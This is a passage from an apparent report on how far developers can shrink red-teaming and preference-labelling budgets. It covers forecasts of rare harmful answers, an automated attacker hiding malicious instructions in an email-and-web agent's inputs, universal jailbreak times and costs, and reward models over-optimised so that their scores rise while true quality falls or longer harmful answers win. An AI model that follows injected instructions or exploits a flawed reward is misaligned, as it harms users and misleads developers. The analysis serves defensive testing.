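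If a forecast of 1 in 1,000 can be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A forecast this imprecise is accurate enough to show that a model needs more work, but not to certify that it meets a strict target.

Jones and colleagues also tested something close to a budget cut by comparing forecasts made from samples of different sizes. They forecast how often a request would pass a chosen danger level when such requests were too rare for the sample to show reliably. The typical error was a factor of about 5.8 with 1,000 requests and about 6.9 with 100, so cutting the sample by 90% made these forecasts only slightly worse. Sample size mattered more for forecasts of the single worst request.

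Harmful answers that are rare for any single request also become likely across many requests. If 100,000 people each send a request with a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one person gets one is 86 per cent. A tester who tried any one of those requests 100 times would almost certainly see no harmful answer.

The method has limits for a developer hoping to replace a long test with a short one. It assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. They checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, but going from thousands of tests to billions of uses is about a millionfold increase. In most of the experiments, they also read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, which outside testers often can't do. Without that access, a tester has to draw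 many answers to each request and count the harmful ones. Jones and colleagues drew 100 per request, and 500 for some substances. At 100 answers each, 1,000 requests need 100,000 answers, so a tester without access can use up a large part of the compute budget on sampling.

They also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that wrote better attacks. This led to the better choice 63 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold in the risk they uncovered, the figure for the forecasts was 79 per cent. The gain is modest, but the forecasts use data the red team would have collected anyway.

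### New kinds of fault or more of the same

A red team's count of successful attacks can keep rising long after the team has stopped learning anything new. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attacker against GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. The model was an agent with tools for files, email and the web, and the attacker tried to make it follow malicious instructions hidden in what it read. Each run lasted 60 seconds and started from a different random seed.

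The attacker found four types of attack in its first 20 runs and no new types in the next 80, although the number of successful attacks grew from 10 to 54. A developer who needs one example of each weakness to fix it could have cut the budget from 100 runs to 20 without missing any of the types found.

That flat stretch shows only that this attacker had stopped finding new results. A different attacker might have found a fifth type right away. When Bhatt and colleagues added a filter that blocked suspicious text, every attack was of the same type, however many runs they made. The number of types also depends on how finely someone sorts the attacks.

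The random seed mattered more than most of the settings that Bhatt and colleagues changed. Across five seeds, one version of the attacker raised between 0 and 16 alarms. The average stabilized after three or four seeds, though they checked this with only one ordering of the five. A team that can do only one run is therefore largely relying on luck. Lengthening a run did not help much. Single runs of 20 and 60 seconds raised no alarms, and a single run of 150 seconds raised one. None of the three produced a confirmed attack.

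Bhatt and colleagues suggest that several different attackers find a wider range of faults than one optimised attacker. The optimised attacker found five attacks, all of one type, while a group of three attackers found two, each of a different type. But one member of the group found both, and with such small numbers the result could easily be due to chance.

Between 70 and 90 per cent of the alarms were false, so a team needs enough staff to check roughly two to nine false alarms for each real attack.

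### Estimating what nobody has found

Software testers face the same question when they decide whether to stop. Many use fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of partly random inputs and check for crashes. Böhme (2018) pointed out in *STADS* that ecologists had already worked on a similar problem. An ecologist catching insects in a forest wants to know how many species the sample has missed, and the best clue is the number of species caught only once.

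The Good–Turing estimate turns this clue into a number. If n observations include f₁ kinds seen exactly once, the chance that the next observation belongs to a new kind is about f₁/n. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds, where S is the number found so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice:

total ≈ S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂).

Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts, of which 50 succeed, and sorts the successes into 12 kinds. Five kinds appeared once, two appeared twice, and the other five appeared 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 times. The chance that the next success is of a new kind is about 5/50, or 10 per cent, and the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 5/10,000, or 1 in 2,000. The Chao1 estimate of the total is about 18 kinds, so roughly six have not yet been found.

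The same log can be used to estimate what the team would have found on a smaller budget. If the team had made only half of its attempts, it would have logged about 25 of the 50 successes. Drawing 25 of the 50 at random, many times over, gives an average of about nine kinds. With half the attempts, the team would have missed about three of the 12 kinds, losing a quarter of the protection if every kind matters equally. Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction. It takes almost no compute, and a developer could do it before deciding on a cut.

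Böhme tried the estimates on a week-long run of a fuzzer against a widely used image-reading library. Each "species" was a different path through the program's code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had appeared only once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared just once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

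The time since the last discovery was a much worse guide, and a manager relies on it when ending a red-teaming exercise because nothing has come up lately. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found nothing new for 18 minutes, yet the Good–Turing estimate put the next new path less than two minutes away. At 24 hours, it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait for another was about 15 minutes.

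Estimates of the total were rougher. Chao1 put it at about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. After the full week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. Stopping after 12 hours would have cut the running time by 93 per cent and still found 91 per cent of that final estimate, though nobody could have known this at the time. The fuzzer never found a crash, so the experiment measured how much of the program it explored, not how many faults it caught.

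Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same estimate to reports from people testing software before release. If each report is a random draw from what users will experience, the number of defects reported exactly once, divided by the total number of reports, estimates the chance that a user will meet an unreported defect. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects.

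| Reports | Average estimate | True chance of an unseen defect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The estimate is called an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. But with 25 reports, it was at or above the true value in only 53 per cent of simulated samples, so a developer relying on one sample of that size would have underestimated the risk almost half the time. If no defect is reported exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic for a small test. The rule of three then gives a safer figure.

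Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that the estimate for a fuzzer describes what the fuzzer will find next, while the estimate for user reports describes what users will encounter. A red team's log likewise describes what that team finds. If its members all share a background or all speak English, the log can look complete while whole areas remain untested. Cutting testers with unusual skills may even make the estimate look better, because their discoveries are often the ones that appear only once.

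The assumptions fail completely for an adaptive attacker. In the invented example, the same team's next success has a 10 per cent chance of being of a new kind. An attacker who knows that the developer has fixed the 12 known kinds will look only for others, so the chance that a successful attack is new is close to 100 per cent. Good–Turing estimates can help a red team decide when it has stopped learning from its present approach, but a developer can't use them to estimate how long a determined outsider would need.

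### Attacks that take hours to develop

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the experts needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one leading model. For another model, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The first attack used a weakness that was already public, while the second required the experts to develop a new method.

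Xander Davies leads a red team at the institute, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He gave two more comparisons in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*.

| What differs | Shorter time to break | Longer time to break |
|---|---|---|
| Model released six months later (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Kind of harm (same model) | 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
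| Developer (recent models) | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

A two-hour test would have broken the weaker side of each comparison but found no jailbreak on the stronger side, even though AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. If a developer shortened the test of the later model from eight hours to six, it would use a quarter less of the experts' time but could miss the jailbreak. The same cut would not have changed the result for the earlier model.

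A two-hour test that finds no break still shows that one group of experts needed more than two hours, which is enough to put off many casual users. But the time to break is censored (known only to exceed two hours), so testers should record the model as "not broken within two hours" rather than "unbroken".

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is testing and what they already know. Testers also learn, so a model that once took them seven hours may take less once they have a suitable method. AISI cautions that getting a model to answer does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. A developer therefore can't assume that a 40-fold rise in time means a 40-fold fall in harm.

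The institute found little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Resistance depended mostly on how much effort developers had put into safeguards, often for only some kinds of harm. A red team with few hours would learn the most about overall weakness by starting with the neglected areas, where ten minutes may be enough. But it would then learn nothing about the biological safeguards, which the developer relies on most and may have put the most effort into.

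### Why hours can have a cliff when attempts do not

When testers try attacks at random, cutting the number of attempts gradually reduces what they find, because each attempt has the same chance of success. Cutting the time available to develop a new attack may cause a sudden loss instead. An expert might have to discover how a safeguard reacts, find a weak point, and then combine several partial successes, and the test would miss the attack if time ran out before the last step worked.

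The next table compares two invented attacks that both take an average of seven hours. The first has the same chance of succeeding in every minute. The second has seven steps that must happen in order, each taking a random amount of time that averages one hour.

| Expert time | Success possible at any moment | Seven steps in order |
|---|---|---|
| One tester, 14 hours | 86% | 99% |
| One tester, 7 hours | 63% | 55% |
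| One tester, 3.5 hours | 39% | 7% |
| One tester, 1.75 hours | 22% | 0.2% |
| Seven testers working separately, 1 hour each | 63% | 0.06% |

Cutting the time from 14 hours to seven reduces the first team's chance of success by about a quarter and the second team's by nearly half. Halving it again to three and a half hours reduces the first team's remaining chance by a little over a third and the second team's by almost nine-tenths. The second team's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, which makes small cuts near the full budget look harmless.

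The last row matters when a developer shortens the testing period and adds testers to compensate. Extra testers can replace calendar time only for work that people can do in parallel. Seven people with an hour each are as good as one person with seven hours if an attack can succeed at any moment. But if the attack needs steps in order, the seven are almost useless unless they share their progress, and even then they have to do the steps one after another.

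Some evidence suggests that real attacks resemble the second column. AISI says its experts had to develop a new method for the seven-hour attack, whereas the ten-minute one reused a known weakness. Böhme's fuzzer, which builds new inputs from earlier successes, also made progress in jumps. Ten minutes into one run, it had reached 70.5 per cent of the program's statements, and the forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7 per cent. The true figure was 83.3 per cent, so a tester who stopped at ten minutes would not have known how much more the next five would cover.

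No published experiment establishes whether red-teaming of language models loses protection gradually or suddenly as expert hours are cut. Such an experiment would require many experts of similar skill to attack the same model with different time limits, and AISI reports only one time per model. Until someone runs it, developers should treat a sudden loss as plausible but unproven.

Expert time can also reduce the compute needed for testing. In tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a model. With these improvements, the model needed to process only about 13 per cent as much text to solve a quarter of the tasks. A team that cut those two weeks to save on salaries would have had to use nearly eight times as much compute to get the same result, or would have underestimated what the model could do.

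### Later results, and the hours needed for a second look

AISI's publication list up to late October 2026 has no second edition of the trends report, so more recent jailbreak times come mainly from developers. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The trends report gave a time of seven hours for biological misuse, but the two figures don't form a trend because they cover different kinds of harm.

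Automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 did not make expert testers redundant, even with a very large compute budget. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security site Penligent's account of the system card. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

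In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* how much an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, or for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to break, and the estimates varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. A tester with $1,000 would have broken at least the weakest model but learned little about the two strongest.

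FAR.AI's result is consistent with AISI's. AISI tested GPT-5.6 before launch, and OpenAI then blocked the attacks AISI reported, so the released model may have been harder to break. AISI's experts may also have been better at this task. Either way, a result of "no jailbreak found" depends on the test as well as the model, and the $14,000 figure is useful because it shows how far the test went.

Better safeguards also increase the number of attempts a red team needs to find a failure. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 per cent. A tester drawing requests at random from that set would need six requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing Sol fail at least once, and 34 for Astra. A red team that made only six attempts on Astra would have a 59 per cent chance of seeing no failure, even though the model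 fails on about one request in 12.

After an attack is found, someone also has to check that the repair works. AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 amount to 24 hours for one tester, enough for three attacks of seven hours each and almost nothing else. If the developer changes its safeguards in response, the tester has to start again on the new version. When testing periods are shortened, this second round is likely to be lost first, because it can't begin until the first round is finished.

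A second round of red-teaming can fail even without a deliberate cut, as AISI's did for GPT-5.5. After AISI reported its six-hour attack, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. Other outside testers checked the final version, and it blocked all the serious attacks confirmed in their campaigns. But the version OpenAI gave AISI had a configuration error, so AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked.

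## How much preference data can be cut?

Developers can probably drop most of their ordinary comparisons and keep most of the improvement in average answer quality if they also train the main model less hard against the resulting reward model. If they cut the data but train as hard as before, the loss of quality can be severe. Average quality is also a poor guide to protection, because a small dataset may contain no examples of the rare requests that do the most harm.

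### From comparisons to a trained model

To build a reward model, developers usually replace the last layer of a language model so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, r. They train it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the labeller chose A is 73 per cent. Training reduces the loss −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. A reward model that has learned nothing gives both answers the same score, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.693.

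The developer then uses the reward model to improve the main model. In best-of-N sampling, the main model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Either way, the answers drift from those the original model would have given. Developers measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers y. Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the new and original models.

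The divergence budget, K, is the most drift the developer allows, so it limits how hard the developer can optimise. It is separate from the money spent on labels. For best-of-N sampling, the drift is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

### The threshold in the 2022 experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic study of how much data a reward model needs, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of experiments they planned, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on different amounts of this data.

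With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data. The larger ones generally improved faster, but they needed nearly as many comparisons to reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so it may be peculiar to their set-up.

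They also checked whether the small datasets had simply given the models too few training steps. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times takes as many steps as training on 8,000 once, but the results were very different.

| Training data | Loss on new comparisons | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, once | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four times | 0.684 | 0.009 |
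| 8,000 comparisons, once | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The repetition didn't change the true reward of the answers the reward models selected, so a developer can't make up for missing comparisons by using more compute on the ones it has.

The threshold looks more like the minimum amount of data needed than a point of sudden collapse. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 2,000 removes 75 per cent of the data and about 82 per cent of the reward model's improvement over chance. By this measure the loss is only slightly faster than proportional, but the resulting reward model is almost useless.

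### A smooth curve up to 300,000 comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, gave a formula for the dependence on data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. The largest true reward that a developer can gain over the original model grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons. If K is large enough, the gain depends only on the data and grows as √(log M), which is extremely slow.

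To test this, they again used a large reward model in place of people, this time with 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, had a small Qwen3 model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-N sampling with each reward model on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average true reward reached at any N.

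With the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the results, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80 per cent for √M and 57 per cent for M. Statistical tests could not distinguish √(log M) from log M for this model, but they favoured √(log M) for the two larger models when the labels contained no errors. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for slow, smooth growth and weaker evidence for the square root.

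The next table shows how much of the gain at 300,000 comparisons would remain after a cut if each form held exactly.

| Comparisons kept | √(log M) | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 90% | 82% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 80% | 63% | 10% |
| 600 | 71% | 51% | 4% |

The 80 per cent of the gain that remains after a hundredfold cut is √(ln 3,000 / ln 300,000), or √(8.0/12.6). On the same curve, halving the data from 300,000 to 150,000 comparisons reduces the gain by about 3 per cent. With M comparisons, the elasticity is 1/(2 ln M), which is 0.04 at 300,000 comparisons and 0.06 at 3,000. Both values are far below 1, the elasticity at which protection and budget shrink in proportion.

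These percentages come from the theoretical forms, not from measurements. The curves Aouad and colleagues fitted also include a constant, which changes the share that remains. If the constant is negative, a hundredfold cut leaves less than 80 per cent.

### Why one study found a threshold and the other did not

In the newer study, Aouad and colleagues did test small amounts of data. They spaced their ten amounts evenly in √(log M), which puts two or three of them below 2,000 comparisons. A threshold like the one from 2022 should have appeared in that range as a bend in the curve.

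Better base models are the most likely reason it did not. Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models, some of them tiny, which had to learn much of what makes an answer good from the comparisons. A modern model has already learned a lot of this. In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with no training as a judge picked the better answer 76 per cent of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. The researchers then trained a second model to write a short list of criteria for each prompt. When the second model was trained on 1,000 examples, its criteria raised the judge's average to 85.6 per cent. Training it on 12,000 examples raised the average only to 86.0. The criteria in the training data came from a much larger AI model, so part of the reduction in human labels depends on that model's knowledge. The benchmarks also measure how well a model judges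 existing answers, which is easier than withstanding optimisation.

The two studies also measured success differently. Gao and colleagues measured the loss on new comparisons and the true reward of the best of 1,000 answers. Aouad and colleagues chose the best N separately for each reward model. A poor reward model may give a small gain at N = 10 and none at N = 1,000, so the choice of N can make a weak result look like a failure. A developer of a real model would have to choose N, or K, without knowing the true reward.

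The researchers in the newer experiment also cut data differently. They reduce M by removing whole prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the run with 3,000 comparisons covers ten prompts. The run with 600 covers two and updates the reward model's weights only once. A developer could instead keep all 1,000 prompts and collect three comparisons for each. That would probably preserve more quality, because the reward model would be trained on a wider range of questions, but the experiment didn't test it.

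Sudden changes may also occur at a much larger scale. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, labelled by users' votes. The loss of their largest model, with 72 billion parameters, fell steadily and then dropped abruptly after about 12.6 million pairs. They suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. This was one training run, so the abrupt drop might not happen again, but a developer who had stopped at 12 million pairs could not have known about it.

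### When the data shrinks and the optimisation doesn't

A reward model's errors matter more the harder a developer optimises against it. The highest-scoring of ten answers is probably good, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 may be one whose score is far too high. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small reward model, the highest-scoring of ten answers was "A sponge", and the highest-scoring of 100 was a passage about tornadoes. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 answers was fairly good again. Averaged over many questions, though, the true reward rises and then falls as the number of answers grows.

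For best-of-N sampling, Gao and colleagues describe the average true reward as

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how quickly over-optimisation sets in. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β). They found that reward models trained on less data gave lower true rewards and over-optimised more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1.0 and β is 0.2 on the full dataset. The true reward peaks at 1.25 when K = 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of roughly 1,400 answers. The developer then cuts the number of comparisons, and α falls to 0.8 while β rises to 0.3.

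| Comparisons | Divergence used | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Reduced dataset, same optimisation | 6.25 | 0.13 |
| Reduced dataset, less optimisation | 1.78 | 0.53 |

After the same data cut, a developer keeps 43 per cent of the gain if it lowers K and 10 per cent if it does not. With the reduced dataset, optimising past a divergence of about 7.1 would make the model worse than it was before optimisation. A developer that never adjusts K could therefore see a sudden collapse where one that lowers it would see a moderate loss.

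The reward model's score would not reveal the problem, because it keeps rising. A KL penalty, which subtracts points for drift during reinforcement learning, may not solve it either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the true reward at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. The developer needs fresh human judgements of the optimised model's answers. With 400 new comparisons between the latest version and an earlier one, it can estimate how often people prefer the latest, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is about 13% of a budget of 3,000 comparisons, but without it the developer has to guess when to stop.

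### How far to reduce the optimisation

Aouad and colleagues' theory also indicates how K should change with the amount of data. They assume the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a developer could see the true rewards, the best of N random answers would beat the average by about σ√(2 ln N). Choosing the best of N uses a divergence of about ln N − 1, so with a divergence budget of K, the gain is close to σ√(2K) when N is large. They prove that no method with the same budget can gain more than σ√(2K).

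The amount of preference data puts a second limit on the gain. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers and, in this simplified model, give no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the developer has information about at most 2pM candidates for that prompt. Even with perfect use of the data, the developer can only choose the best of these, which gives a gain of about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

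The lower of the two limits applies, and they are equal when K is about ln(2pM), which is ln M plus a constant. With a smaller K, the developer doesn't get the full benefit of the data, and with a larger K, it optimises for differences between answers that the comparisons can't reliably establish.

Nobody knows p for a real model, but the adjustment to K doesn't depend on it. Cutting the data from 300,000 comparisons to 3,000 lowers ln M by ln 100, or 4.6, so K should also fall by about 4.6. For best-of-N sampling, this means making N a hundred times smaller. With the method that Aouad and colleagues prove can come close to the limit, roughly √M replaces M, so N would be only ten times smaller.

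The rule is a guide to how K should change, but it doesn't give a value for K. K never exceeded 8.0 in their experiments, yet the gain kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons, where ln M is 12.6. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-N sampling for a similar effect, so a K that suits one method is wrong for the other.

Collecting comparisons in several rounds, each on the latest model's answers, should also delay over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning implies that k rounds raise the final true reward by an amount proportional to log k. But the formula assumes every round produces an equally good reward model, so it doesn't cover a developer who splits a fixed number of comparisons into smaller batches. Each extra round also takes time.

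### Cheaper labels

A developer can also keep the number of comparisons and spend less on each one, which usually means more wrong labels. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones by 1 − 2ε of the total, and the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to match the precision of error-free labels. The multiple is 1.6 at an error rate of 10 per cent, 6.3 at 30 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent. If careful labellers are wrong 10 per cent of the time and quick ones 25 per cent, a quick label is worth buying only if it costs less than about 39 per cent as much as a careful one.

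Because reward grows so slowly with data, random errors in a large dataset should do limited damage. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with 33.6 per cent of the labels reversed, and the true reward still grew smoothly with the number of comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy fell from 84 to 76 per cent when the researchers replaced half of the training labels with random ones, and to 53 per cent when they replaced all of them. Many random labels are right by chance, so replacing half of the labels is much milder than reversing half.

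However, a reward model can get much worse while its accuracy barely falls. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, and trained two reward models on the results. Reversing 10 per cent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers halved when 16 per cent of the labels were reversed for the smaller model, and 33 per cent for the larger. At 50 per cent, the labels carried no information, and using the reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, although the score it gave the chosen answer still rose with the number of answers. A reward model trained on these labels tended to give longer answers higher scores.

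Real labelling errors are also more harmful than random ones because they cluster on difficult comparisons. When Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels, choosing the clearest comparisons, the small reward model disagreed with one trained on the original labels on about 23 per cent of pairs. When the reversed labels were in the closest comparisons, it disagreed on about 40 per cent, nearly as many as after reversing half of all labels at random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF are already noise, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Some of this "noise" must be genuine differences of opinion, but a developer who buys quick labels may still have little margin for further errors.

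Labellers may not notice their own mistakes. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices, but sometimes presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The participants did not object in 91 per cent of 200 such trials. Asking labellers to justify their choices is therefore a weak form of quality control.

Taking more time over each label seems to help a lot. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added newly checked comparisons to the training data of a reward model that averaged 71.0 points on several benchmarks. They varied how carefully people checked the comparisons.

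| What the labellers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| AI-written notes on what to look for as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| A full protocol, with search engines and AI tools to check facts and code | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Replacing the full protocol with quick labels would lose seven-eighths of the gain. The quick labels may have added nothing, because reward models trained on the three batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. By contrast, a developer on the √(log M) curve could discard 99 per cent of its comparisons and lose only a fifth of the gain. The two results use different measures, but together they suggest reducing the number of labels before reducing their quality.

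AI-written labels are the cheapest, but in the same project they helped very little on their own. The score rose by 0.1 points when AI judges alone filtered the new comparisons, and by 2.3 points when people did. AI judges did 0.9 points better when they could see similar comparisons that people had already labelled. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons, many with AI-written labels, brought no improvement. Today's models are better judges than those of mid-2025, so the gap between AI and human labels may have narrowed. A developer can still save money by paying for a small set of careful human labels and having AI judges imitate them.

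Votes from public forums can also replace some paid labels. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters first on Stack Exchange votes and then on about 7,000 human comparisons. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench was 94.5 per cent, against 90.7 per cent without the votes. But with 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, adding the votes lowered accuracy from 91.8 to 89.5 per cent.

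### Fewer labellers or fewer labels per question

When several people label the same item, each additional label tends to add less information. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this on datasets of people's judgments about the emotions in conversations. On one dataset, the first extra label reduced the error in predicting the rest of the panel by 0.58, and the second reduced it by 0.22. Spreading a fixed number of labels across more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14. Preference comparisons may behave differently, but the result supports keeping many prompts and dropping repeat labels.

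Using many labellers helps less on a small budget. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge is while ranking AI models. Adding judges made the ranking worse when there were few comparisons, because each judge supplied too little data to estimate its reliability. With many comparisons, more judges improved the ranking and reduced the influence of any one judge's biases. A developer who shrinks its dataset should probably shrink its pool of labellers too, though the labellers in a very small pool may share the same blind spots.

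Choosing which answers to compare can save more than either. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), picking the most informative pairs gave the best ranking of 100 items at most budgets tested. The ordinary Bradley–Terry approach needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat it. The gain may be smaller for a reward model, which has to score answers nobody has ranked.

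### Average quality and rare harm

The √(log M) law describes average answer quality on ordinary prompts. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the prompts involved coding, and the true reward was a general score of answer quality. Their results don't show whether the model with 80 per cent of the gain would refuse to help someone build a weapon.

Simple arithmetic suggests that rare cases lose protection first. Suppose one comparison in 1,000 concerns a particular kind of dangerous request, and the developer discards comparisons at random.

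| Comparisons kept | Expected number about the dangerous request | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 300 | Almost zero |
| 30,000 | 30 | Almost zero |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 600 | 0.6 | 55% |

Discarding whole prompts instead is much riskier. A random sample of ten prompts has only a 1 per cent chance of including a topic that makes up one prompt in 1,000. The reward model may still generalise to that topic from other dangerous requests, but if it did not, the average score would hardly change.

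In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a reward model learned common patterns first. People in their Stack Exchange data usually preferred the longer answer. Early in training, the model judged 82 per cent of those pairs correctly, but only 57 per cent of the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. Its accuracy on the latter then rose slowly throughout training. This matters for safety because a refusal is often shorter than the harmful answer it should replace. A reward model trained on too little data may therefore favour the harmful answer because it is longer. Wu's experiments suggest that poor labels strengthen the same bias.

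More data doesn't guarantee better safety either. Without the forum votes, Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models had the following accuracies on a benchmark called RMB:

| Training comparisons | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 74.3% | 72.7% |
| About 100,000 | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| About 800,000 | 78.7% | 62.9% |

The three datasets come from different sources, so their content may explain the decline in harmlessness better than their size does. On RewardBench's safety questions, all three models scored about 91 per cent. But a developer who looked only at helpfulness would have chosen the dataset whose model scored worst on harmlessness.

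Some safety judgements can seemingly still be learned from cheap labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions stayed between 74 and 90 per cent at every noise level short of completely random labels. People tend to agree about obviously dangerous requests, so even poor data carries a clear signal. Labellers are more likely to disagree about unusual or disguised requests, so we can't assume the same for those.

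Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, trained an agent to collect apples in a virtual world without falling off the edge. People watched short clips and drew curves to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. With fewer curves the agent's performance declined gradually, and about 250 of the 700 curves were enough for it to plateau. The test measured performance by apples eaten, so the result doesn't show whether an agent trained on fewer curves fell more often.

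None of these experiments varied the number of comparisons and then counted harmful answers from the optimised model, so they don't show whether protection declines gradually or collapses. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing which comparisons to discard. If 300 of its 300,000 comparisons concern dangerous requests, it can keep all 300 and fill the rest of a 3,000-comparison dataset with ordinary ones. It can also fine-tune the main model directly on examples of safe answers, which doesn't require a reward model.

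## How few examples of safe behaviour are enough?

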